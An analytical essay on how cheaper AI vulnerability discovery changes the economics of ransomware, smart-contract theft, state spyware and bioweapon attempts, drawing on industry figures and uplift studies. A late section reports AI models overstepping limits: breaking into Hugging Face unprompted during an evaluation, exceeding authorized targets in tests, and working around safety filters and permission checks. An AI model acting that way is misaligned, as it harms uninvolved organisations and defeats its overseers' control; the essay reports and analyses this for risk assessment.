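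Ransomware gangs also built brands. A victim will pay for a decryption key only if it expects the key to work, and it can't sue the gang if the key fails. A gang known for restoring files can therefore charge more than an unknown one.

Lyne and MacColl conclude that access to victims is "not a limiting factor" for ransomware, and that flaws found by tools such as Mythos are unlikely to change the number of victims much. They cite the Cl0p gang's 2023 attack on the file-transfer program MOVEit, which exposed the data of more than a thousand organisations. Cl0p showed signs of struggling to manage so many victims at once. This is good evidence that one gang ran out of staff, but a gang that can automate its correspondence will be able to manage more victims.

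RUSI also argues that criminals innovate mainly when their income falls, so it is sceptical that they will soon adopt fully automated ransomware. By the same reasoning, though, gangs would start looking for new methods if fewer victims paid.

Laundering doesn't seem to be holding ransomware back. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, and had grown from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 in a few years. Ransom payments were about $820 million, or 1% of the total. Not every launderer will work for a ransomware gang, since ransoms attract police attention, but even if ransoms tripled, they would equal only about 3% of that total. The cash-out limits in the earlier examples apply much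 more to bank fraud than to ransomware in 2026, where gangs seem to be shorter of victims who will pay than of ways to launder the money.

### What another victim is worth

Chainalysis's first estimate of ransom revenue for 2025 was $820 million, about 1% higher than its first estimate for 2024. According to SC Media's *Ransomware incidence spike met with plummeting payment rates*, Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and raised it to $892 million as it traced more payments. It expects that the 2025 total could rise to $900 million in the same way. Comparing the 2025 estimate with the revised 2024 figure is therefore misleading, because it shows an 8% fall.

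Revenue was flat even though gangs claimed 50% more victims, which implies that the average claimed victim brought in about a third less than in 2024. Gangs may exaggerate their claims, so the true fall could be smaller. The share of victims who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported by Computing. The median payment, however, rose from $12,738 to $59,565 in a year.

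Coveware, which helps victims of extortion respond, sees fewer cases but in more detail. The payment rate in its cases was 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (Help Net Security's *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows*). It fell to a new low in the second quarter of 2026, when 15% of victims paid in cases where attackers had only stolen data (Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026)). The rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80% of cases ended without a payment (Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026)). The average payment that quarter was $1,025,278 and the median was $400,000.

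Sophos, a security company, found no such decline. In its *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data had been encrypted paid, close to the average for the past four years. Part of the difference between Sophos's and Chainalysis's rates comes from who is counted. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of the attacks in Sophos's survey, so if no other victims paid, 27% of all the attacks led to a payment, close to Chainalysis's figure for 2025. But who is counted doesn't explain why Chainalysis's rate fell by half in a year while Sophos's stayed level.

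A gang deciding whether to attack one more company cares about the payment rate only as part of a larger sum:

value of another victim = (chance of payment × average payment) − cost of handling the victim

The share of victims who pay and the average payment can move in opposite directions. Among clients of GuidePoint, another company that negotiates with gangs, the share who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000 (Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The expected payment per client therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. Over the same year, Coveware's figures imply a rise from about $87,000 to about $200,000, because the average payment nearly tripled. Both results are uncertain because GuidePoint handled only 29 cases in the later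 quarter, about six of which ended in payment, and a few huge ransoms can change Coveware's average a lot.

The cost of handling a victim makes the value of extra access more sensitive to the payment rate. Suppose a victim takes 200 hours of work, as in the earlier example, and the gang values an hour at $200, for a cost of $40,000. If one victim in five pays $300,000, the expected payment is $60,000, and the gang gains $20,000 per victim on average. If only one in ten pays, the expected payment drops to $30,000, and the gang loses an average of $10,000 per victim, so it wouldn't attack even if the access were free.

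Cl0p's record best illustrates how this has played out. The gang has repeatedly bought a zero-day in widely used business software, copied data from as many organisations as possible before anyone noticed, and threatened to publish it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates how many organisations each campaign affected and how many of them paid.

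| Software attacked | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | More than 100 | Close to 25% | About 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, early 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | – |

The Accellion exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Cl0p probably earned tens of millions from it, so a cheaper exploit would have made little difference to the decision to attack. Cl0p's later MOVEit campaign had about 20 times as many victims as its GoAnywhere campaign but only two or three times as many payers. Coveware's estimates draw on its own clients and could be some way off for other victims, but the share of victims who paid fell too steeply for the makeup of one company's caseload to explain it.

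The data stolen through Cleo was not very sensitive, which might have explained why nobody paid. But in 2025 Cl0p attacked Oracle's E-Business Suite, where the data was often sensitive and victims generally couldn't work out what had been taken, and Coveware still saw some of the lowest engagement and income of any Cl0p campaign. In 2021 those conditions would have produced many payments.

Victims have learned that they can't check whether a gang has deleted their data. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from the software company Klue. After a ransom was reportedly paid, it emerged that a second criminal group also had samples of the data. Paying also doesn't remove the duty to tell regulators about a breach.

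Extra access still makes gangs money in some cases. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the Akira gang used a single vulnerability to attack medium-sized companies in record numbers, and that its payment rate was above average. Akira follows the older model of encrypting a victim's systems, so a victim who pays gets a way to unlock them, which it needs and can test. A flaw that lets a gang lock up a company's systems is therefore worth more than one that only exposes its files. Coveware expects some gangs to go back to encryption for this reason.

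When fewer victims pay, attackers earn less, but victims' losses don't fall in proportion. About 97% of MOVEit victims paid nothing, but they still had to investigate the theft and often notify customers. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $1.7 million, up 11% in a year. Lower payments reduce harm mainly when criminals give up as a result, and so far they haven't. Cl0p went ahead with the Oracle campaign after earning little or nothing from Cleo, and gangs claimed a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026).

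This is partly why forecasts differ so much. RUSI looks at what limits the gangs' income and expects little change from new flaws. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, looks at the victims' costs and warns that losses could multiply as AI speeds up discovery. Surnow expects small firms to suffer most, because they can't afford good security and don't have access to the best models. Both forecasts could be right if criminals respond to low payment rates by attacking more companies, since gang income could then stay flat while victims' costs rise.

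### Earning more from the same victim

A ransomware gang that can't get more victims to pay can try to get more money from each victim. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used models to search the Enron emails for secrets, at a cost of less than 70 cents per employee. They argued that ransomware could search every machine it infects in the same way and adjust its demand to what it finds.

Suppose a gang has 100 victims. Ten would pay up to $1 million each, 30 would pay up to $200,000 each, and the rest won't pay at all. If the gang has to demand the same amount from everyone, the best it can do is demand $1 million and collect $10 million from the first ten. If it can tell the victims apart, it can also collect $200,000 from each of the 30, for a total of $16 million. Its income rises by 60% without any new access, and future victims are worth more to it on average.

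Ransomware gangs tend to copy whole databases but lack the people, and often the English, to go through them. RUSI thinks AI may first change ransomware by helping gangs search this data, and reports early signs that it is happening. A group called FulcrumSec used a language model to search a victim's files for leverage and used the results in the negotiation. In March 2026 a criminal marketplace called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data taken in ransomware attacks. There is little evidence so far that many gangs are searching stolen files with AI or selling data through such marketplaces.

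The two uses face different obstacles. A model that finds the most embarrassing document in a stolen archive makes the threat worse, but it doesn't make the promise to delete the data more believable. Victims have stopped paying in large part because they don't believe that promise. The Enron experiment showed that a model can find secrets, but it did not show that their owners would pay to keep them private.

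Some owners will, though. The Silent Ransom Group has targeted law firms, which hold their clients' secrets, and its large ransoms pushed the average payment reported by Coveware up to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026. Surnow reports that one firm paid $19 million that year. The group telephones employees while posing as IT support, and has sent people into offices to copy files. It didn't need a software flaw, so cheaper discovery would have added little. But making stolen files cheaper to read could help such a group find similar secrets in less obvious places than law firms.

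Selling data to other criminals avoids the problem of trust, because the gang doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything. A buyer can use a stolen password or an invoice with bank details directly. If such sales are profitable, data from victims who refused to pay will still bring in money, and the fall in payment rates will do less to discourage attacks. But many buyers would want the data for fraud, and those who used it to steal from bank accounts would need money mules.

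### When a flaw pays out directly

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, the shared public ledger behind a cryptocurrency. They hold money and release it according to rules written in their code. One might run a lending service where borrowers deposit one currency to borrow another. If the rules contain a mistake, an attacker may be able to withdraw other people's money with a few valid instructions. The attacker doesn't have to move through a network, negotiate with the victim or wait for a decision. Nearly every step between discovering the mistake and taking the money can happen in a single transaction, although the thief still has to launder the proceeds.

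In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a test built from 405 contracts that thieves had attacked between 2020 and 2025. The models worked on simulated copies of the blockchains. Ten models together produced working exploits for 207 of the contracts, and would have taken about $550 million at the prices of the time. Some of the models may have learned about the older attacks in training, so the 34 contracts that thieves attacked after the start of March 2025 are a fairer test. The models exploited 19 of those, and would have taken up to $4.6 million.

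Anthropic also tried two models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together. Searching all the contracts with the cheaper model, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, which left a profit of $218. The profit was trivial, but the test was an early demonstration that an automated search for new flaws could pay for itself without human help.

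Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, worked out how much money a flawed contract has to hold before searching for it is worthwhile. They built a system that succeeded on 63% of the cases in a standard test set and would have taken $9.33 million in total, though a single contract accounted for $8.59 million of that. The break-even point depends on three things:

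break-even value = cost of checking one contract ÷ (share of contracts with a flaw × share of the money the finder keeps)

They found that if one contract in a thousand has a flaw, attackers break even when a flaw is worth $6,000, while defenders who search for flaws to report them need it to be worth $60,000. Both figures are consistent with a search cost of $6 per contract, if attackers keep the full value and defenders receive a 10% bounty. Anthropic's search found flaws at a similar rate, about one in 1,400 contracts, but cost less per contract, so its break-even point was $1,738 per flaw.

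The tenfold gap comes from the bounty and would disappear if owners did the checking themselves. An owner who spends $6 to check a contract with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw comes out ahead once the contract holds more than $6,000, the same threshold as the attacker's. But the owner has to check before launch, because many contracts can't be changed afterwards.

The formula has no term for labour, negotiation or a victim's willingness to pay, so the break-even value falls in proportion to the cost of discovery. Both tests used models from 2025. If the cost of checking a contract has since fallen tenfold, as the cost of finding Xint's Chrome flaw did between July and September 2026, Anthropic's break-even value would drop from $1,738 to about $174. Discovery accounts for close to 100% of the cost here, so making it cheaper should lead to more theft almost immediately.

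Even so, thieves can't take more than the flawed contracts hold. In Anthropic's search, a tenfold fall in cost would have raised the thief's profit from $218 to more than $3,300, but the victims would have lost the same $3,694. Once a thief has emptied a contract, the next thief to find the flaw gets nothing. Losses rise when cheaper searches reach contracts that nobody had checked, or find flaws that earlier searches had missed. If the contracts that become worth searching hold only a few hundred dollars each, thieves would have to empty a great many of them to add much to total losses.

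Most of the money that thieves take from the cryptocurrency industry as a whole doesn't depend on this kind of flaw. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that thieves took more than $3.4 billion in 2025, about 59% of it for North Korea. Nearly half of the total came from one theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. The hackers had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, and the staff unknowingly approved the theft.

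## Attackers who are not seeking profit

Most government hackers want information, although North Korea's also steal cryptocurrency. A spy agency that reads a foreign minister's email doesn't have to sell it, negotiate with the minister or launder money. In Becker's condition for an attack, the monetization cost disappears, and the gain is whatever the information is worth to the government. Monetization also doesn't matter to people who attack out of anger, conviction or boredom, such as the teenagers who stole cars for fun and posted the videos online. All of these attackers still need a way in, the time and skill to use it, and a motive.

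### Who uses secret flaws

Google attributed only nine of the 90 zero-days it counted in 2025 to groups seeking money. For the first time in Google's records, Charrier and colleagues attributed more to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware to governments, than to governments' own espionage groups. China-linked groups alone used at least ten, so the vendors and their customers must have used at least eleven.

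| Zero-days used in attacks, by Google's count | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 78 | 90 |
| China-linked espionage groups | 12 | 5 | At least 10 |
| North Korean state groups | – | 5 | 0 |
| Groups seeking money | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Spyware vendors and their customers | – | – | More than all state espionage groups |

Google couldn't attribute every zero-day to a group, and its figures count flaws rather than operations, so the total can rise without spies reading any more phones. Phone makers have added so many layers of protection that several exploit chains in 2025 needed three or more flaws. Google gives this as one reason why zero-days in phone operating systems rose from nine to 15 in a year.

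The number of zero-days attributed to a country's hackers can be a poor measure of the damage they do. Google attributed no zero-days to North Korean hackers in 2025, but Chainalysis estimates that they stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year.

### What a government would do with more exploits

A large intelligence agency can easily afford to buy software flaws. Fourteen of the zero-days of 2025 were in edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar machines that connect an organisation to the internet, and China-linked groups concentrated on these. The broker Crowdfense offers $100,000 for a firewall exploit. All 14 would have cost $1.4 million at that price, which is less than an agency with several thousand employees spends on salaries in a week. Such an agency is more likely to run short of skilled operators, analysts to read what they steal, or permission from politicians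 who would have to answer for a failed operation. A government that wants to destroy things also has to worry about retaliation and about damage spreading far beyond the target, as happened with WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

Some evidence suggests that even large states want more flaws than they have. In a 2025 campaign that Google attributes to China-linked spies, the intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. Google suggests they may have wanted it to help find new zero-days, which they would have less reason to do if they already had all the flaws they could use. But source code is worth stealing for other reasons too. Charrier and colleagues also see more Chinese groups exploiting the same flaw soon after it becomes public, and infer that the groups share exploits. Sharing gives a state more use from each flaw, much as cheaper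 discovery would.

Buyers of phone spyware attack far fewer people than criminals do. WhatsApp, which has more than two billion users, said that spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group targeted about 1,400 of them in the spring of 2019. In January 2025 it said that spyware from another vendor, Paragon, had targeted about 90. These are single campaigns that WhatsApp detected, so the yearly total across all vendors must be much higher. Still, a criminal with the same exploits would have tried to reach as many phones as possible.

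High prices are one reason for this restraint. In 2016 The New York Times reported that NSO charged $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a $500,000 installation fee. At $65,000 a phone, an agency will watch a suspected terrorist or a leading dissident, but probably not everyone who attended a protest. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged a high price for each email account, which suggests that its customers also chose their targets individually.

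Fear of losing the exploit also limits how many people an agency attacks, because each additional target might notice the attack and report it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit would cost $5 million to replace and that each additional target adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure. Attacking one more person then has an expected cost of $5,000. If a replacement cost only $500,000, the expected cost would fall to $500, and it would become worthwhile to attack a local journalist whose messages are worth $2,000 to the agency.

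Cheaper discovery could also let governments buy spyware they can't afford today. A vendor pays for an exploit once and spreads the cost over all its customers. Suppose a vendor with ten customers spends $12 million a year on exploits and $8 million on everything else. It needs $2 million a year from each customer to cover its costs. If exploits become 90% cheaper, it needs only $920,000 from each, so a regional police force with an annual budget of $1 million could become a customer. Charrier and colleagues say that vendors have already given a wider range of customers access to zero-days than ever before. Intellexa continues to sell spyware to customers who pay well, even though the United States sanctioned it in 2024.

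How much a government gains from finding another flaw depends on what limits its spying. A major power with more targets than its operators can handle gains little, while a small agency that wants to spy on fifty critics but can't get into their phones gains a great deal. Records of ransom payments don't capture the harm to those critics, such as a prison sentence or an exposed source. Models may also ease the labour shortage, since much of what an agency pays analysts to do is pick out secrets from emails, as models did in the Enron test.

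### People who want to cause mass harm

Terrorism with chemical or biological weapons is usually considered unlikely because very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, very few have the practical skills to do it with such weapons, and hardly anyone has both the desire and the skills. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both in the 1990s, along with plenty of money and trained scientists, but it still killed far fewer people than it had hoped.

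Recent evidence of intent is limited and hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026) counts five cases in *Anthropic report*. That is few for such a widely used product, but Anthropic could report only the cases it noticed. Research that could support a weapons programme also doesn't prove that anyone wanted a weapon. All five cases did involve scientists, though, rather than the beginners on whom much of the debate concentrates.

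The reply to the argument from rarity is that one success could do more damage than all ordinary crime in a year, so even a small rise in its probability matters. The following numbers are all invented. Suppose that 30,000 people have the necessary skills and that one person in a million would cause mass death if they could. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.03. Suppose also that such a person has a 1% chance each year of carrying out an attack, and that an attack would cause $1 trillion in losses. Then:

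expected loss per year = skilled people × share with intent × yearly chance of an attack × loss per attack

= 30,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $300 million

If AI gives the skills to ten times as many people, the expected loss rises to $3 billion a year. The increase is more than 26 times the total losses in the earlier example of ten ransomware groups. Yet almost nobody would notice a change, because the chance of going ten years without an attack would fall only from 99.7% to 97%.

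A decade without an attack is therefore weak evidence that AI has made no difference, but for the same reason, observation can't confirm the danger. Estimating the risk means multiplying the number of skilled people, the share with intent and the yearly chance of an attack, and nobody can measure any of these well. If each were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. When Google DeepMind described its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it called such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to decide which scenarios deserved attention.

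The assumption that skill and intent are unrelated could also be wrong in either direction. Someone angry enough to want mass death may lack the patience for months of frustrating laboratory work, even with good instructions. On the other hand, someone who hasn't tried because success seemed hopeless may try if a chatbot makes it seem possible. Most of these extra attempts would fail, and some would lead to arrests.

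AI would cause no deaths if nobody wanted to misuse it, but the harm can be large even if few people do. A 3% rise in ransomware attacks adds 3% to a loss that society already bears every year. With attackers who are not seeking profit, the same small percentage applies to the chance of an event that society may never recover from. Protective measures also change that chance proportionally, so if suppliers' checks on orders halve the yearly chance of an attack, they cancel the effect of a doubling in the number of skilled people.

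### A cheap find followed by hard steps

In 2022, researchers set drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and it proposed 40,000 in six hours, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, 2026). An attacker needs more than the discovery of a toxic molecule to cause harm. Many scientists still consider existing safeguards sufficient, according to the same article.

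Each of the 40,000 molecules was only a prediction, comparable to a candidate report in software but much harder to check, because someone has to make the molecule and test it. The researchers made none of them. If making and testing one molecule cost $10,000 (another invented figure), checking the whole list would cost $400 million, and the cost of the six hours of computing would be negligible.

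Few attackers also need new molecules, because textbooks already describe toxic substances, just as the CVE list already describes published software flaws. An attacker who can't make or use a known toxic substance gains nothing from 40,000 unknown ones. Discovery therefore accounts for almost none of the total effort and expense of an attack.

The later steps differ from those of a cyberattack in ways that mostly favour the defender. An exploit can be copied for free, but each batch of a physical weapon needs its own materials, equipment and labour, and making it can injure the people involved. People planning mass murder also have no market for recruiting partners like the one ransomware groups use to find affiliates, because any new partner might go to the police and few criminals would take part at any price.

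Chemical and biological weapons differ in how harm grows with effort. An attacker needs roughly twice as much material to poison twice as many people, so chemical attacks are non-scalable in Herley's sense. A contagious disease could spread without further work by the attacker, so the effort required would have little to do with the number of victims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) prioritizes tests of biological ability over chemical ability because the potential harm is more severe. The same reduction in effort therefore matters more for biology, provided that it comes in a step that actually stops people.

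### Does AI help beginners in a laboratory?

AI models can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, but the answers help only attackers who can act on them. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly split them into two groups. One could use the internet but no AI, and the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They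 received goals and a well-equipped laboratory, but no instructions beyond safety training and a lesson in using AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did no better, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate from 6% to 12%.

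Measures of partial progress suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

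Suppose the yearly chance of an attack in the invented example changed by the same ratio. This is a big assumption, because an ordinary laboratory task is very different from an attack. The expected loss would then go from $300 million to $426 million a year, and could be anywhere between $222 million and $786 million. So a trial can find no significant difference without ruling out a change that most people would care about.

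As the weeks passed, participants with only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The AI group ordered supplies sooner than the internet-only group but got the right ones no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong materials.

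People disagree about what held the beginners back. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the feel for a technique that comes only with practice. If so, a better chatbot would change little, and the barrier should last for years. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat records and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, AI developers have been removing the barrier since the trial ended.

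Rodriguez and Mak work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as do Jia and Bostock. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience for protection, because some kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. It argues persuasively that tacit knowledge is not a permanent barrier, but better advice in a transcript does not show that people could complete the experiment. Only another trial with current models could show how many more people would succeed.

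A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave biology tasks on a computer to ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific background. With AI they were about four times as accurate as without it. The two studies' results probably differ because people in a laboratory must still do the physical work after they have the answer. An attacker who could pay someone else to do that work would be in a position closer to that of the people in the computer study.

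### How AI companies rate their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both divide the risk into help with known weapons and help with new ones. OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as able to meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It calls this a precaution, names hands-on laboratory skill as one of the main bottlenecks, and says further laboratory trials may change its conclusion. It doesn't think the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

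Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reaches similar conclusions. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with a basic technical background (such as an undergraduate science degree) produce known weapons. It considers the risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

The companies differ more over which attacker to worry about. OpenAI defines its lower rating around novices, who lack practical skill, while Anthropic puts more weight on well-funded groups. When it released the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and that its judgment about new weapons was "much less clear" than for previous models. A well-funded group can hire people with good laboratory skills, but it may be unable to recruit one of the few leading specialists in a field.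 A lone beginner can't carry out the work, so expert advice is of little use to them. The same model could therefore remove the main obstacle for a well-funded group without helping a beginner much.

Anthropic's outside experts also disagreed among themselves. They scored the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from zero to four. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. Biology experts gave a median of two, meaning that it saved an expert useful time. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. Reviewers found quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward. Beginners on the criminal forums had the same trouble with code.

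In another Anthropic exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the general microbiologists'. AI had made up for most of the missing expertise, at least in the written plans. But the exercise tested only planning, and the specialists still spotted trade-offs that the model had missed.

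British officials also give a mixed picture. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports a warning from the head of the security service MI5, but also a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that models still struggle to complete a biological design from start to finish. The evidence so far suggests that AI has made expert knowledge much easier to obtain, has had a smaller and poorly measured effect on practical work, and has no known effect on how many people want to cause mass death. Whether that is reassuring depends mostly on how much harm one thinks an attack could do. A software company can accept a slightly higher chance of a break-in because it will recover, but a society cannot be sure of recovering from a pandemic, so it has good reason to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive.

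### Attacks that nobody wanted

The attackers discussed so far have all been people who decided to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal evaluation in which nobody had told them to attack anything (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sistany concludes that an attack no longer requires a human to choose the target.

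Most of the reasons for expecting cheap discovery to cause little harm are facts about people. Few people want to attack, those who do have limited time, they need a way to get paid, and they would rather stay out of prison. None of this limits a model that breaks into a system because doing so helps it finish a task. The number of such attacks depends on something else:

unwanted attacks = tasks given to AI agents × share in which the agent tries to break in × chance that it succeeds

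The number of tasks is growing quickly because people find agents useful for ordinary work, so the first term can rise even if nobody wants an attack. The second term depends on how developers train and restrict their models, and it can vary widely. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

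That is a large improvement, but a model that scores zero in a test could still have a small rate in use. If OpenAI had run the test 300 times, a true rate of up to about 1% would still have been plausible. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around its safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses the company monitored during internal use, usually to complete what the user had asked for. These were not attacks on other companies, but they show why tiny percentages matter. If agents worked on ten million difficult tasks a day and tried to break into something in one of every million, there would be ten attempts a day that no person had asked for.

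Cheaper discovery directly increases the third term. An agent that tries to get past a barrier does almost no harm if it can't find a flaw, but it gets through if it can find a new one in minutes. Finding the flaw is often a minor part of the work for human criminals, but it may be the only remaining obstacle for an agent already making the attempt. The remaining protection has to come from the developer, who can isolate, monitor and stop the agent, and from the defences of the target system's owner.

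The threat of punishment still has some influence, but only on the company that runs the agent, which can be sued or regulated. The damage per incident may also be modest, since a ransom wouldn't help a model that is pursuing a test score. But criminals leave most organisations alone because attacking them would earn too little for the effort, and an agent doesn't choose its targets by what they would pay. It could break into a small charity or a university department that no extortionist had considered, because a file it needed was there.

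## When defenders find and fix the same flaws first

Ransomware gangs, spies and stray AI agents can't use a flaw that the system's owner has already fixed. Cheaper discovery also helps defenders, so it can reduce harm, but only if defenders find the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and the fixes reach users' machines in time.

### Is finding flaws worthwhile?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether researchers' efforts to find flaws helped users. He compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, the maker publishes the flaw and a fix together, and attackers then go after machines whose owners haven't installed the fix. If an attacker finds it first, attacks happen in secret until somebody notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and attackers go after the unfixed machines as in the first case.

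The researcher therefore spares users the secret phase. But if the researcher had kept quiet, perhaps nobody else would ever have found the flaw, and there would have been no attacks at all. Publishing reduces expected harm only if:

chance that an attacker also finds the flaw × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

If the public phase does twice as much harm as the secret one, the chance of rediscovery has to exceed two-thirds for finding and fixing a flaw to reduce harm. That chance depends on how many flaws there are. If a program contains ten flaws and attackers will find five of them, each flaw has a one in two chance of being found. If the program contains 10,000 flaws and attackers will still find five, the chance is one in 2,000, so a researcher who fixes one has almost certainly fixed a flaw that no attacker would have found.

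Nobody can count undiscovered flaws, so Rescorla tested indirectly whether searching uses up a limited supply of them. If it does, people should find fewer flaws in any one version of a program as it ages. Using a public database, he found no statistically significant decline that he considered reliable in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, in a way that he knew would exaggerate any decline, the average flaw lasted about four years before discovery. That implies a flaw had a 22% chance of being found in any given year.

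He concluded that the data gave little support for finding and publishing flaws, even if the search were free. He reached this conclusion even though some of his assumptions favored finding and publishing, such as treating every second finder as an attacker. But he couldn't measure how hard people were searching. If more people joined the search as the easy flaws ran out, the number of finds could stay level while the stock of remaining flaws shrank. His rule also assumes that attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, but they ignore about 99% of public flaws. That weakens the case against publishing, unless attackers would have ignored the same flaws had they found them first.

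### Few flaws or many

Suppose defenders search a program first and fix whatever they find, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Attackers then search too, but some of the flaws they would have found are no longer there:

usable flaws = attackers' finds × (1 − defenders' fixes ÷ total flaws)

In the table, "attackers' finds" means the flaws their search would have found in the original program. Searching gets cheaper at the same rate for both sides, and each side spends as much as before.

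| Cost of discovery | Defenders' fixes | Attackers' finds | Usable flaws if the program has 100 | Usable flaws if the program has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 10 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| One-third | 57 | 30 | 12.9 | 29.8 |
| One-fifth | 95 | 50 | 2.5 | 49.5 |

With 10,000 flaws, the two sides hardly ever find the same one, so attackers get nearly the full benefit of cheaper search. With 100 flaws, attackers gain at first, but they end up worse off than when they started if search keeps getting cheaper. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a similar but more general result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. More investment helps attackers when both sides invest little, but once both invest a lot, it helps defenders, who can hope to find every flaw. An early rise in attacks therefore wouldn't prove that cheap discovery favours attackers in the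 long run.

Real programs don't stand still, though. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) adds the flaws that programmers keep introducing:

change in undiscovered flaws = new flaws − flaws found − flaws removed in other ways, such as by deleting old code

Suppose programmers add 50 flaws a year, and defenders find flaws at a yearly rate of 10% of the undiscovered stock. The stock settles at 500, because at that level defenders find 50 a year. If AI makes their search ten times as effective, they initially find flaws at a rate of 500 a year. As the stock shrinks, that rate gradually falls back to 50 a year, and the stock settles at 50 flaws rather than zero.

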